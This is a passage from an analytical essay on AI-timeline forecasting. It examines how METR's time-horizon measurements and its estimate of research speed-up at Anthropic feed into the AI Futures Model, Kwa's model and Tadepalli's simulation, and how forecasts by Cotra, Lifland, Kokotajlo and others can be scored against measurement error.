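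Some of the difference comes from the parameters and some from the final adjustments. With Halstead's parameters, the model gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%, which moved his 90th percentile from about 2035 to 2050. Kokotajlo made his distribution slightly narrower than the model's, while Lifland again allowed extra time for unknown mistakes and data shortages.

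These adjustments are legitimate, since a model cannot correct for a mistake that its authors have not noticed. Lifland had pushed his AI 2027 dates later for the same reason, and by December 2025 he considered the later dates more accurate. But the late ends of the ranges reflect how likely each author thinks progress is to stall for decades. They depend very little on the precision of METR's data, and better data would narrow them only if it changed the author's mind about a stall. When a reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians were not getting closer, Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

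Lifland's 10th percentile was mid-2027 in both December and August, while his 90th moved from 2085 to 2070. Part of that change may be because the two forecasts answered different questions. In August the authors stated for the first time that their dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, they had not agreed on whether to include deliberate slowdowns.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

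In November 2026, METR's study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic changed the forecasts more than any horizon measurement had. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study lasted eleven weeks and included about 15 interviews and internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff and AI use. METR compared the pace since October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

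| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2x; 1.3x or 3x would not be surprising |
| Main analysis of Anthropic's capability index | 1.9x, with a 95% interval of 1.5x to 2.8x |
| Other ways to analyse the index | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Analysis with models from all developers | 1.4x |

The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. The data also include unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and no other change of pace.

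METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. This share is much less certain than the pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought that factors other than AI had probably mattered more in late 2025. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis or calculate their own error range.

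The 95% interval of 1.5x to 2.8x covers only the main analysis. The wider range of 1.3x to 3x accounts for more sources of uncertainty, but METR didn't assign it a probability. A forecaster who uses the wider range in a simulation has to choose one, such as 80% or 95%.

### Filtering simulated futures to match one estimate

Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's figures imply a 1.7x speed-up due to AI. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, the speed-up is 2^0.8, or about 1.74. Even with Kokotajlo's parameters, their August model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at less than 4%.

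Rather than rebuild the model, they kept its existing parameter distributions and selected only the simulated trajectories that matched the 1.7x speed-up. They also tried several simpler methods. The selected trajectories have unusual combinations of parameters. In the median one, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
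| Filtered model, 1.7x in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Same, and also 1.2x in May 2026 | later than February 2027 |
| Research taste, extended at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Automation levels that Anthropic reports, extended | late 2027 |
| Growth in AI's uplift per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Self-reported uplift of research staff, extended exponentially | mid-2028 |

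The authors' overall forecast was that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August, their median dates had been considerably later.

For research taste, the date is July or September depending on whether the calculation includes parameter uncertainty. This two-month difference is only the shift in the central date, not the size of the error. Including uncertainty can widen the range of dates by years while hardly moving its middle. For example, if the pace is the only uncertain input, the median date is the date implied by the median pace, however uncertain the pace is.

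METR's own range matters much more. Suppose the September date assumes progress at twice the historical pace from November 2026 onwards, a wait of about ten months. If the wait shrinks in proportion to the pace, 3x gives SAR around June 2027 and 1.3x gives February 2028. A pace of about 1.5x is enough for SAR in 2027, but METR's all-developer estimate of 1.4x would delay it to January 2028. The 2027 forecast therefore holds for much of METR's range but not all of it, even before counting any error in the extrapolation.

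Selecting trajectories that match 1.7x has a more basic problem, because it treats the estimate as nearly exact. A range for the filtered dates shows how much trajectories with a 1.7x speed-up differ from one another. It leaves out the possibility that the true speed-up was 1.3x or 2.4x. To carry METR's error through, the forecaster should keep all the trajectories and give each one a weight:

weight = exp(−(ln s − ln 1.7)² / (2τ²))

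Here, s is the AI speed-up in that trajectory, and τ is the standard error of METR's estimate on a logarithmic scale. As τ approaches zero, this becomes the filter.

The weights usually shift the median as well as widening the range. Most of the August trajectories had smaller speed-ups, and trajectories that match moderately poorly can together carry a lot of weight if there are thousands of them. Suppose the August model had a median speed-up of 1.25x and a 4% chance of exceeding 1.7x. METR's range of 1.3x to 3x, with 80% of the acceleration due to AI, implies an AI speed-up of 1.2x to 2.4x. The weighted median speed-up is about 1.4x if that is an 80% range and about 1.5x if it is a 95% range. Either would probably give a later SAR date than February 2027.

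This correction relies on the August model, and there are good reasons to doubt that model. Its authors suspected that some of its assumptions were wrong and examined several explanations, but reached no firm conclusion. Mowshowitz, who was not surprised by METR's result, points out that six weeks earlier the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5x. Other specialists had expected less, including Ryan Greenblatt, who had predicted 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. If the August model's spread should have been twice as wide on a logarithmic scale, the weighted median rises to between 1.5x and 1.6x.

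A surprise this large can mean that the world is on one of the model's rare trajectories, that METR's estimate is too high, or that the model is wrong. Filtering assumes the first explanation and leaves few simulations to work with. Out of 10,000 runs, fewer than 400 would reach 1.7x and even fewer would be close to it, so the 10th and 90th percentiles would depend on a few dozen runs at most. The result is also sensitive to small changes, since the extra condition for May, an earlier estimate of 1.2x, was enough to delay the dates.

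The simpler methods are a useful check because not all of them need the filter. But they are not independent of one another. Several rely on Anthropic's reports about its own work, and the authors call METR's assessment the largest influence on their new forecast.

### A model without time horizons

Thomas Kwa built a simpler model because he thought the AI Futures Model depended too much on a poorly defined time horizon. His has 8 parameters instead of 33. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* sets it out in three equations:

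growth of S per year = R × S^(1−β)

R = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

S is the efficiency of AI software, C is computing power and L is human labour. R is research output, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. E is the effective compute at which that share reaches one half, and σ is the same logistic function as in METR's success curve. As f rises, people concentrate on the remaining tasks. If AI does three quarters of all research tasks, each remaining task gets four times as much human labour.

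| Input | Value | Fixed or drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5x a year | Fixed |
| Share of research automated in January 2026 | 25 to 50% | Drawn |
| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 | Drawn |
| Increasing difficulty of improvements, β | 0.3 to 1 | Drawn |
| Combined returns to labour and compute, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 | Drawn |
| Labour's share of those returns | 0.12 to 0.35 | Drawn |
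| Human labour | doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year | Fixed |
| Computing power | 2.6x a year until 2029, then slower | Fixed |

Kwa drew the uncertain inputs independently from triangular distributions, in which the probability rises in a straight line from zero to a peak, then falls in a straight line back to zero. The median date for more than 99% automation is late 2032, although another passage gives mid-2032. Slow automation and increasingly difficult improvements delay the date most.

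The model uses no horizons, so METR's measurement error does not affect it. Its values come from judgement instead. Kwa describes them as educated guesses based on other models and on asking around, and says the whole project took about 15 hours. He puts little weight on the exact dates. He also sees no practical way to test the model on earlier years, because AI did too little research before 2025.

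Kwa's distributions make the range of dates narrower than his doubts justify. A triangular distribution gives no chance to values beyond its ends. He also draws each input independently, which lets optimistic and pessimistic guesses cancel out, although someone who is too optimistic about one input may well be too optimistic about others. And he names the measurement of software progress as one of two key uncertainties, yet fixes its growth at 5x a year.

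In a rough calculation with central values for the other inputs and steady growth in efficiency and compute, efficiency growth of 5x a year gives 99% automation in late 2031, close to the model's own median. Tadepalli pooled four published estimates of efficiency growth into a distribution ranging from about 1.5x to 7.5x a year. The slow end of that range gives a date of mid-2036 and the fast end gives late 2030, a spread of nearly six years. Kwa argues that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone slows it down. Efficiency growth at the slow end of Tadepalli's range would make that claim doubtful even if progress didn't hit a wall.

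### METR's interval as a growth rate

Tadepalli used METR's uncertainty more directly than any of the other forecasts. He started from the TH1.1 doubling time of 131 days and its 95% interval of 107 to 161 days, and converted each number into a continuous growth rate:

growth rate per year = ln 2 × 365 / doubling time in days

The resulting central value is 1.93, with an interval of 1.57 to 2.36. He drew growth rates from a lognormal distribution with that centre and spread. This is a good choice because the draws can never be negative and the interval is almost symmetric in proportional terms, as a lognormal's would be. The upper bound is about 22% above the centre, and the centre is about 23% above the lower bound.

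Tadepalli's simulation estimates only whether progress would keep accelerating, and gives no date. Knowing horizon growth exactly, and no other input, would remove a 0.00 share of the uncertainty in the result. One reason is that progress in software efficiency is a tighter limit than progress in capability in 80% of the draws. But even in the calculation of capability, METR's interval contributes only about 2% of the variance of the result on a logarithmic scale. In that calculation, Tadepalli multiplies horizon growth by an estimate of how much research work lies in tasks of each length, and divides by other quantities that are known only roughly.

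His interval still omits uncertainty about which years to use for the trend, a choice he made explicitly. He preferred the trend since 2023 because it covers the period in which companies have used frontier AI for research. Using METR's 196-day doubling time since 2019 would lower the central growth rate to 1.29, below the interval's lower bound. The capability condition would still hold at his central values, so the choice changes little in this model.

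Tadepalli's method also partly protects against one error in METR's scale. If METR overestimates the time that long tasks take more than it does for short ones, horizons appear to grow too fast. But long tasks also appear too common, so each doubling of the horizon seems to automate less of the remaining work. The two errors would cancel exactly if the horizons and the distribution of task lengths were based on the same distorted times. In practice they cancel only partly, because he estimated the distribution from the 96 tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, while METR's horizons also depend on tasks with estimated times.

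Tadepalli cautions that his 49% result is the share of draws from plausible inputs, not the probability of a software-driven intelligence explosion. His data come from different periods, and the model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments.

### The same questions for each forecast

The questions about thresholds, fixed inputs, related inputs and conditions apply to all of these models, even those that do not extend METR's trend.

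| Question | AI Futures Model, August | Filtered model, November | Kwa's model | Tadepalli's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the event? | AC | SAR | More than 99% of AI research automated | Lasting acceleration without extra compute or staff |
| What comes from outside the simulation? | Projected compute and staff, last updated in December 2025 | The same projections, and METR's speed-up | Compute, staff and initial efficiency growth | Fixed compute and staff |
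| Which inputs vary together? | Growth in coding ability and in research taste | The same, plus any links that the filter creates | None | None, though growth in research staff affects both conditions |
| What does the result assume? | Development as fast as technically feasible | No substantial deliberate slowdown | No wall, with compute growth slowing after 2029 | Past rates are a guide to future ones |

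All four models also need a rule for converting capability into automated work, and METR's data provide little evidence about what that rule should be. Kwa's and Tadepalli's rules imply different times for AI to go from doing 50% of research to doing 99%. In Tadepalli's model, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do, so at his central growth rate this would take about 19 months. Kwa's central values, with steady growth in effective compute, imply about five years.

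Tadepalli's estimate of 19 months ranges from 15 to 23 months across the 95% interval for METR's doubling time, but from 13 to 47 months across his range for the distribution of task lengths. A survey of how researchers divide their working hours between short and long tasks would therefore narrow the estimate more than another round of horizon measurements would.

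## How to check stated date ranges against what happened

As far as outsiders can tell, neither AC nor SAR had arrived by early December 2026, so nobody can yet score the date ranges directly. Indirect evidence comes from forecasters' predictions of METR's horizons for the end of 2026, their predictions of the pace of AI progress, and their repeated revisions to their dates. The horizon forecasts have held up well so far. *AI 2027* predicted a somewhat faster pace than what happened, and one forecast from August 2026 was too slow, though probably by less than its authors' figure suggests.

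Readers can also check the early part of a date range once it has passed. Lifland's simulation for *AI 2027* gave a 10% chance of a superhuman coder before October 2025, and none appeared. This counts only slightly against the forecast, which gave that outcome a 90% chance.

### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

In January, Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon that METR would report by the end of 2026. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40. The record at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Extrapolating the trend since 2019 gave slightly less than 20 hours, and Cotra raised this to 24 because growth might have sped up recently. Her median required 2.3 doublings in the 13 months after Opus 4.5's release, or one every 5.7 months.

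Seven weeks later she called her software forecasts "much too conservative". METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, only one doubling short of her year-end median with ten months to go. She now guessed over 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could measure it. That guess is understandable given the 12-hour estimate, which grows to about 96 hours by 31 December at 3.6 months per doubling. But METR's noise-corrected estimate for Opus 4.6, 7 hours 38 minutes, grows to only 61 hours at the same rate.

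In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours on the newer tasks. The table uses a lognormal curve through Cotra's three percentiles to show where several possible outcomes fall in the January forecast.

| Possible outcome | Hours | Percentile of the January forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 on TH1.1, if nothing had beaten it | 12 | 11th |
| Best public models on the newer tasks, November | 27 | 58th |
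| The same, extended to 31 December at 3.6 months per doubling | 35 | 73rd |
| 3.6 months per doubling ever since Opus 4.5 | 61 | 94th |
| Cotra's guess in March | over 100 | 99th or higher |

Cotra's January forecast predicted the reported time horizon very well, and the March correction went too far. The March criticism looks better when judged by the growth rate, because horizons doubled every 3.6 months, much faster than her median required. These conclusions conflict because the 27 hours and the 4 hours 49 minutes come from different task suites. Cotra wrote in January that METR would need new tasks to measure even 24 hours accurately, and that adding them would change the mix somewhat.

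When the task suite changes, errors in human times may also no longer cancel out, as they usually do when a forecast is scored. If METR had kept the same tasks, the systematic error in human times that ErnestScribbler examined would have affected Cotra's starting point and the outcome equally, and her score would not have changed. The new tasks have their own human times, and the errors in those may differ from the old ones.

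One press account, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), puts the November result at about a working week. Taken literally, that is 40 hours, which is Cotra's 80th percentile. It is probably a loose description of METR's result, so 27 hours is the better figure to score the forecast against.

Another of her forecasts is not affected by the change of suite. When the leading model had 154 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, she gave a median of 169 for the top score at the end of 2026. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra had reached 166 by autumn. The index has been rising by about 15 points a year, so the last three points would take a little over two months. That would bring the top score close to her median by the end of the year, which supports the favourable verdict. However, the index covers much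 more than software, and Claude Fable 5.1 led Astra by 167 to 164 on a separate score for software benchmarks.

Forecasts about longer time horizons will be harder to score. Cotra doubts that a month-long project is a single task in the way that fixing one bug is, because several people can usually divide it up. An AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much larger projects by splitting them among copies of itself. One of her colleagues proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team needs, instead of the time one person needs. If METR adopted that measure, its results could no longer settle forecasts stated in one person's working hours.

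### Including the error in the outcome

METR's estimate of 27 hours lies inside the range from 15 to 40, but the true horizon may lie outside it. How a scorer should handle this depends on what the forecaster predicted. A forecast of the figure METR will report already has to allow for METR's errors, so the scorer should compare it directly with the published figure. If the forecast is of the true horizon, the scorer has to correct for the error in METR's estimate. Cotra's forecast mixed the two. Her median was for the reported figure, but she described her 80th percentile as probably 40 hours "in reality", because she thought METR might be unable to measure a horizon that long.

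Suppose that she meant the true horizon throughout. The calculation has three steps:

1. Express the error in doublings. The usual factor of two gives a standard deviation of 0.51.
2. Add the error from the new suite. The move to TH1.1 shifted two recent models by up to 55%, so half a doubling is a reasonable guess. The total is √(0.51² + 0.5²) = 0.71 doublings.
3. Measure the distance from the estimate to each end of the range. The lower end is log₂(27/15) = 0.85 doublings away, or 1.19 standard deviations, and the upper end is log₂(40/27) = 0.57 doublings away, or 0.79 standard deviations.

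If all true values were about equally plausible beforehand, the true horizon has a 12% chance of being below 15 hours and a 21% chance of being above 40, which leaves a 67% chance that it is between 15 and 40 hours. Counting only measurement error, that chance is 82%. If the upper bound on METR's new estimate is as loose as the one for Opus 4.6 was, the chance is about 59%, even before adding any error from the new suite.

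The forecast therefore probably succeeded, but that proves little, because a much wider range would also have contained the outcome. The March guess does worse by the same calculation. With a total error of 0.71 doublings, the probability that the true horizon is above 100 hours is less than 1%. It rises to around 7% only if the new estimate is as uncertain as the one for Opus 4.6.

Forecasters should set the allowance for measurement error before they know the result. Otherwise they can excuse almost any miss by deciding afterward that the measurement was noisier.

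### What METR's staff expected

In late 2025, when the record was 2 hours 42 minutes, the METR researcher Nikola Jurkovic informally asked colleagues to forecast the longest horizon by the end of 2026. On average, twelve respondents gave a 68% chance that it would pass 16 hours, and ten gave a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours. A lognormal curve through these two points has a median of about 22 hours, close to Cotra's. Reaching 22 hours required a doubling about every 4.4 months, and one reader objected that this was far above the trend.

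The horizon has passed 16 hours, an outcome the staff had given a 68% probability. The usual way to score such answers is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The staff's score on this question is (1 − 0.68)² = 0.10.

The 32-hour question is still open. The staff would score 0.08 if METR's highest figure stays below 32 hours and 0.50 otherwise. If the frontier keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach about 35 hours by the end of the year, so the result may depend on which models METR tests in time. Counting only measurement error, there is also about a one in three chance that the true horizon has already passed 32 hours.

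The staff had also given only about a 60% chance that the question would have a clear answer, because METR had too few tasks longer than eight hours. METR published a comparable figure only after building new tasks. The poll was rough, with about half of the respondents in technical research, and the average doesn't show how much individuals disagreed.

Some earlier expectations were too high. ryan_greenblatt saw reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, 1.8 doublings lower. He described a possibility without giving percentiles, so nobody can score it as a range. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were too high on almost every benchmark and much too low on AI companies' revenue. These errors show no common bias towards fast or slow progress.

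### How far reality has kept up with *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* contains many dated predictions, so it can be tested in a different way. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared each predicted number with what happened and expressed the result as a pace, where 50% means that progress was half as fast as in the scenario. They and their colleagues have published several averages of these paces.

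| Date | Pace | What the figure averages |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | about 65% (58 to 66%) | Categories of prediction, combined in different ways |
| February 2026 | mean 75%, median 84% | Individual predictions |
| July 2026 | about 75% | Preliminary analysis with more data |
| August 2026 | 70 to 90% | Several choices of measures and averaging methods |

The rise from 65% to the August range does not show that AI progress sped up. In February, the choice between averaging categories and averaging individual predictions already moved the result from 65% to as much as 84%. For the August figure, Lifland and colleagues also removed older predictions, including benchmark scores for mid-2025. In one of these, the scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%.

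Other predictions did much better. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than companies did in the scenario. Much of the shortfall in AI's speed-up of software research arose because the authors had lowered their starting estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025.

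The result for time horizons depends heavily on which version of the forecast is used for comparison. Horizons at 80% success grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the team's original graph, which contained an error. The prediction was therefore accurate judged by the model run, but much too fast judged by the graph. Both are fair tests, but the comparison with the graph tests what the public saw.

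Lifland and colleagues estimated that progress at a constant 75% of the scenario's pace would bring AC in mid-2027, and Kokotajlo gave early 2028 for 60%. Counting from the scenario's publication in April 2025, both dates imply that AC would take about 20 months at the scenario's full pace. On that basis, the August range of 70 to 90% puts AC between February 2027 (at 90%) and September 2027 (at 70%).

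A constant pace is a strong assumption. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. When Lifland and Kokotajlo allowed for slower growth in training compute and staff, it ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030. More help from AI would make the dates earlier.

Naam judges the scenario much more harshly, comparing it with work inside AI companies. At 80% success, the scenario's horizons were 111 times as long as the one OpenAI reported for internal work and 114 times as long as Google's. Most of this gap is the difference between benchmarks and real work, a factor of 33 to 41. That leaves *AI 2027* about three times too high on the benchmark scale, still a sizeable miss of about one and a half doublings. The larger ratios are mainly a test of whether benchmark horizons carry over to research, which the authors did not examine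 in their grading.

These figures don't directly test the team's date ranges, because the scenario described one possible future. At a pace of 75%, automated coding would still arrive well within the ranges that Lifland and Jurkovic published in April 2025.

### The revision test

Revisions can be informative before an event happens. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance by a certain date and expects a report that will raise this to 50% or lower it to 20%. For 30% to be right today, the chance of the higher value must be one third, since 1/3 × 50 + 2/3 × 20 = 30. If the forecaster thought a rise to 50% more likely than that, today's probability should already be higher. In general, a well-calibrated forecaster's expected change is zero:

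probability today = average of the probabilities the forecaster might give later

The rule concerns averages, so it allows many small moves in one direction if there is a small chance of a large move back. But repeated large moves in the same direction suggest that the earlier ranges were too narrow or in the wrong place.

The rule holds for probabilities and average dates, but only roughly for medians. As months pass without the event, the forecaster rules them out, so the median tends to move later even without news. If the chance of the event were the same each month until it happened, the median would move one month later every month. A median that keeps moving earlier therefore needs more explanation than one that slowly moves later.

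Kokotajlo's median for AC was late 2029 at the start of 2026, mid-2028 in April and November 2027 in August. It moved earlier by about 18 months and then by about seven months, roughly two years in total. In November he and his co-authors also moved the dates for SAR earlier.

This run is too short to prove a pattern, though it looks like one. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, two would go in the same direction half the time, three a quarter of the time, and six about 3% of the time. Lifland's medians also moved to earlier dates in April and August, but he and Kokotajlo used the same model and largely the same data, so his revisions add little independent evidence.

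The choice of starting point also matters. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) had put full coding automation three to five years later than the *AI 2027* model did. With that change included, the sequence is one large move later followed by several smaller moves earlier. Kokotajlo and colleagues stressed in April that they had always said they would update in both directions. That counters a charge of steady bias, although moves of several years each way would also suggest that the ranges were too narrow. In this case the ranges were wide. Lifland's 80% range in December 2025 ran from mid-2027 to 2085, which included all his later medians.

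The size of a revision can also be checked. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives an event probability p, the chance that the stated probability ever rises to q is at most p/q. In August, Lifland gave AC a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030. A straight line between these points gives about 18% by the end of 2027. In November, all the authors thought that SAR, a later stage than AC, would probably arrive in 2027, so their probability for AC by the end of that year must have been above 50%. A well-calibrated forecaster would make a jump that large at most 0.18 / 0.50 = 36% of the time, so Lifland's revision, though large, is far from showing that his August range was wrong.

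### An outcome with a forecast probability below 4%

In the clearest apparent failure, the most aggressive August model assigned a probability of less than 4% to the 1.7x speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred in November. The model's range may have been too narrow, an unlikely outcome may have occurred, or the true speed-up may be well below 1.7x.

An unlikely outcome is easier to believe because the authors made many predictions and drew attention to the one that was most wrong. But they didn't pick this quantity at random, since their forecasts depend on it.

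A small calculation shows how much error in METR's estimate matters. With the median of 1.25x assumed earlier for the August model, its standard deviation on a scale of natural logarithms is s = 0.18. For METR's implied range of 1.2x to 2.4x, the standard error τ is 0.27 if that is an 80% range and 0.18 if it is a 95% range. The chance of an estimate of at least 1.7x is

1 − Φ(ln(1.7 / 1.25) / √(s² + τ²))

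where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. The answer is 17% with the larger error and 11% with the smaller one, instead of 4%. The model gave a low chance to a true speed-up of 1.7x, but a much higher chance to METR reporting one by mistake or by a mixture of real acceleration and error.

A different reading of the data reduces the surprise further. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's capability index and found that a single jump at Claude Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fit the data quite well. If AI caused 80% of that increase in the growth rate, its contribution was about 1.5x. Even without measurement error, the August model in this example assigned a 17% chance to a contribution at least that large. dprkay excluded some AI models to fit these lines, so they are a reason for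 doubt rather than a better estimate.

With METR's error included, the result is almost no evidence about how wide the model's range should have been. A model with the same median and twice the spread would have given an estimate of 1.7x about the same probability as the original did, because it spreads its probability over more values. A model centred on 1.5x would have given that estimate one and a half to two times the probability. The August model was therefore probably centred too low, but the evidence is modest, and the 4% figure overstates the failure.
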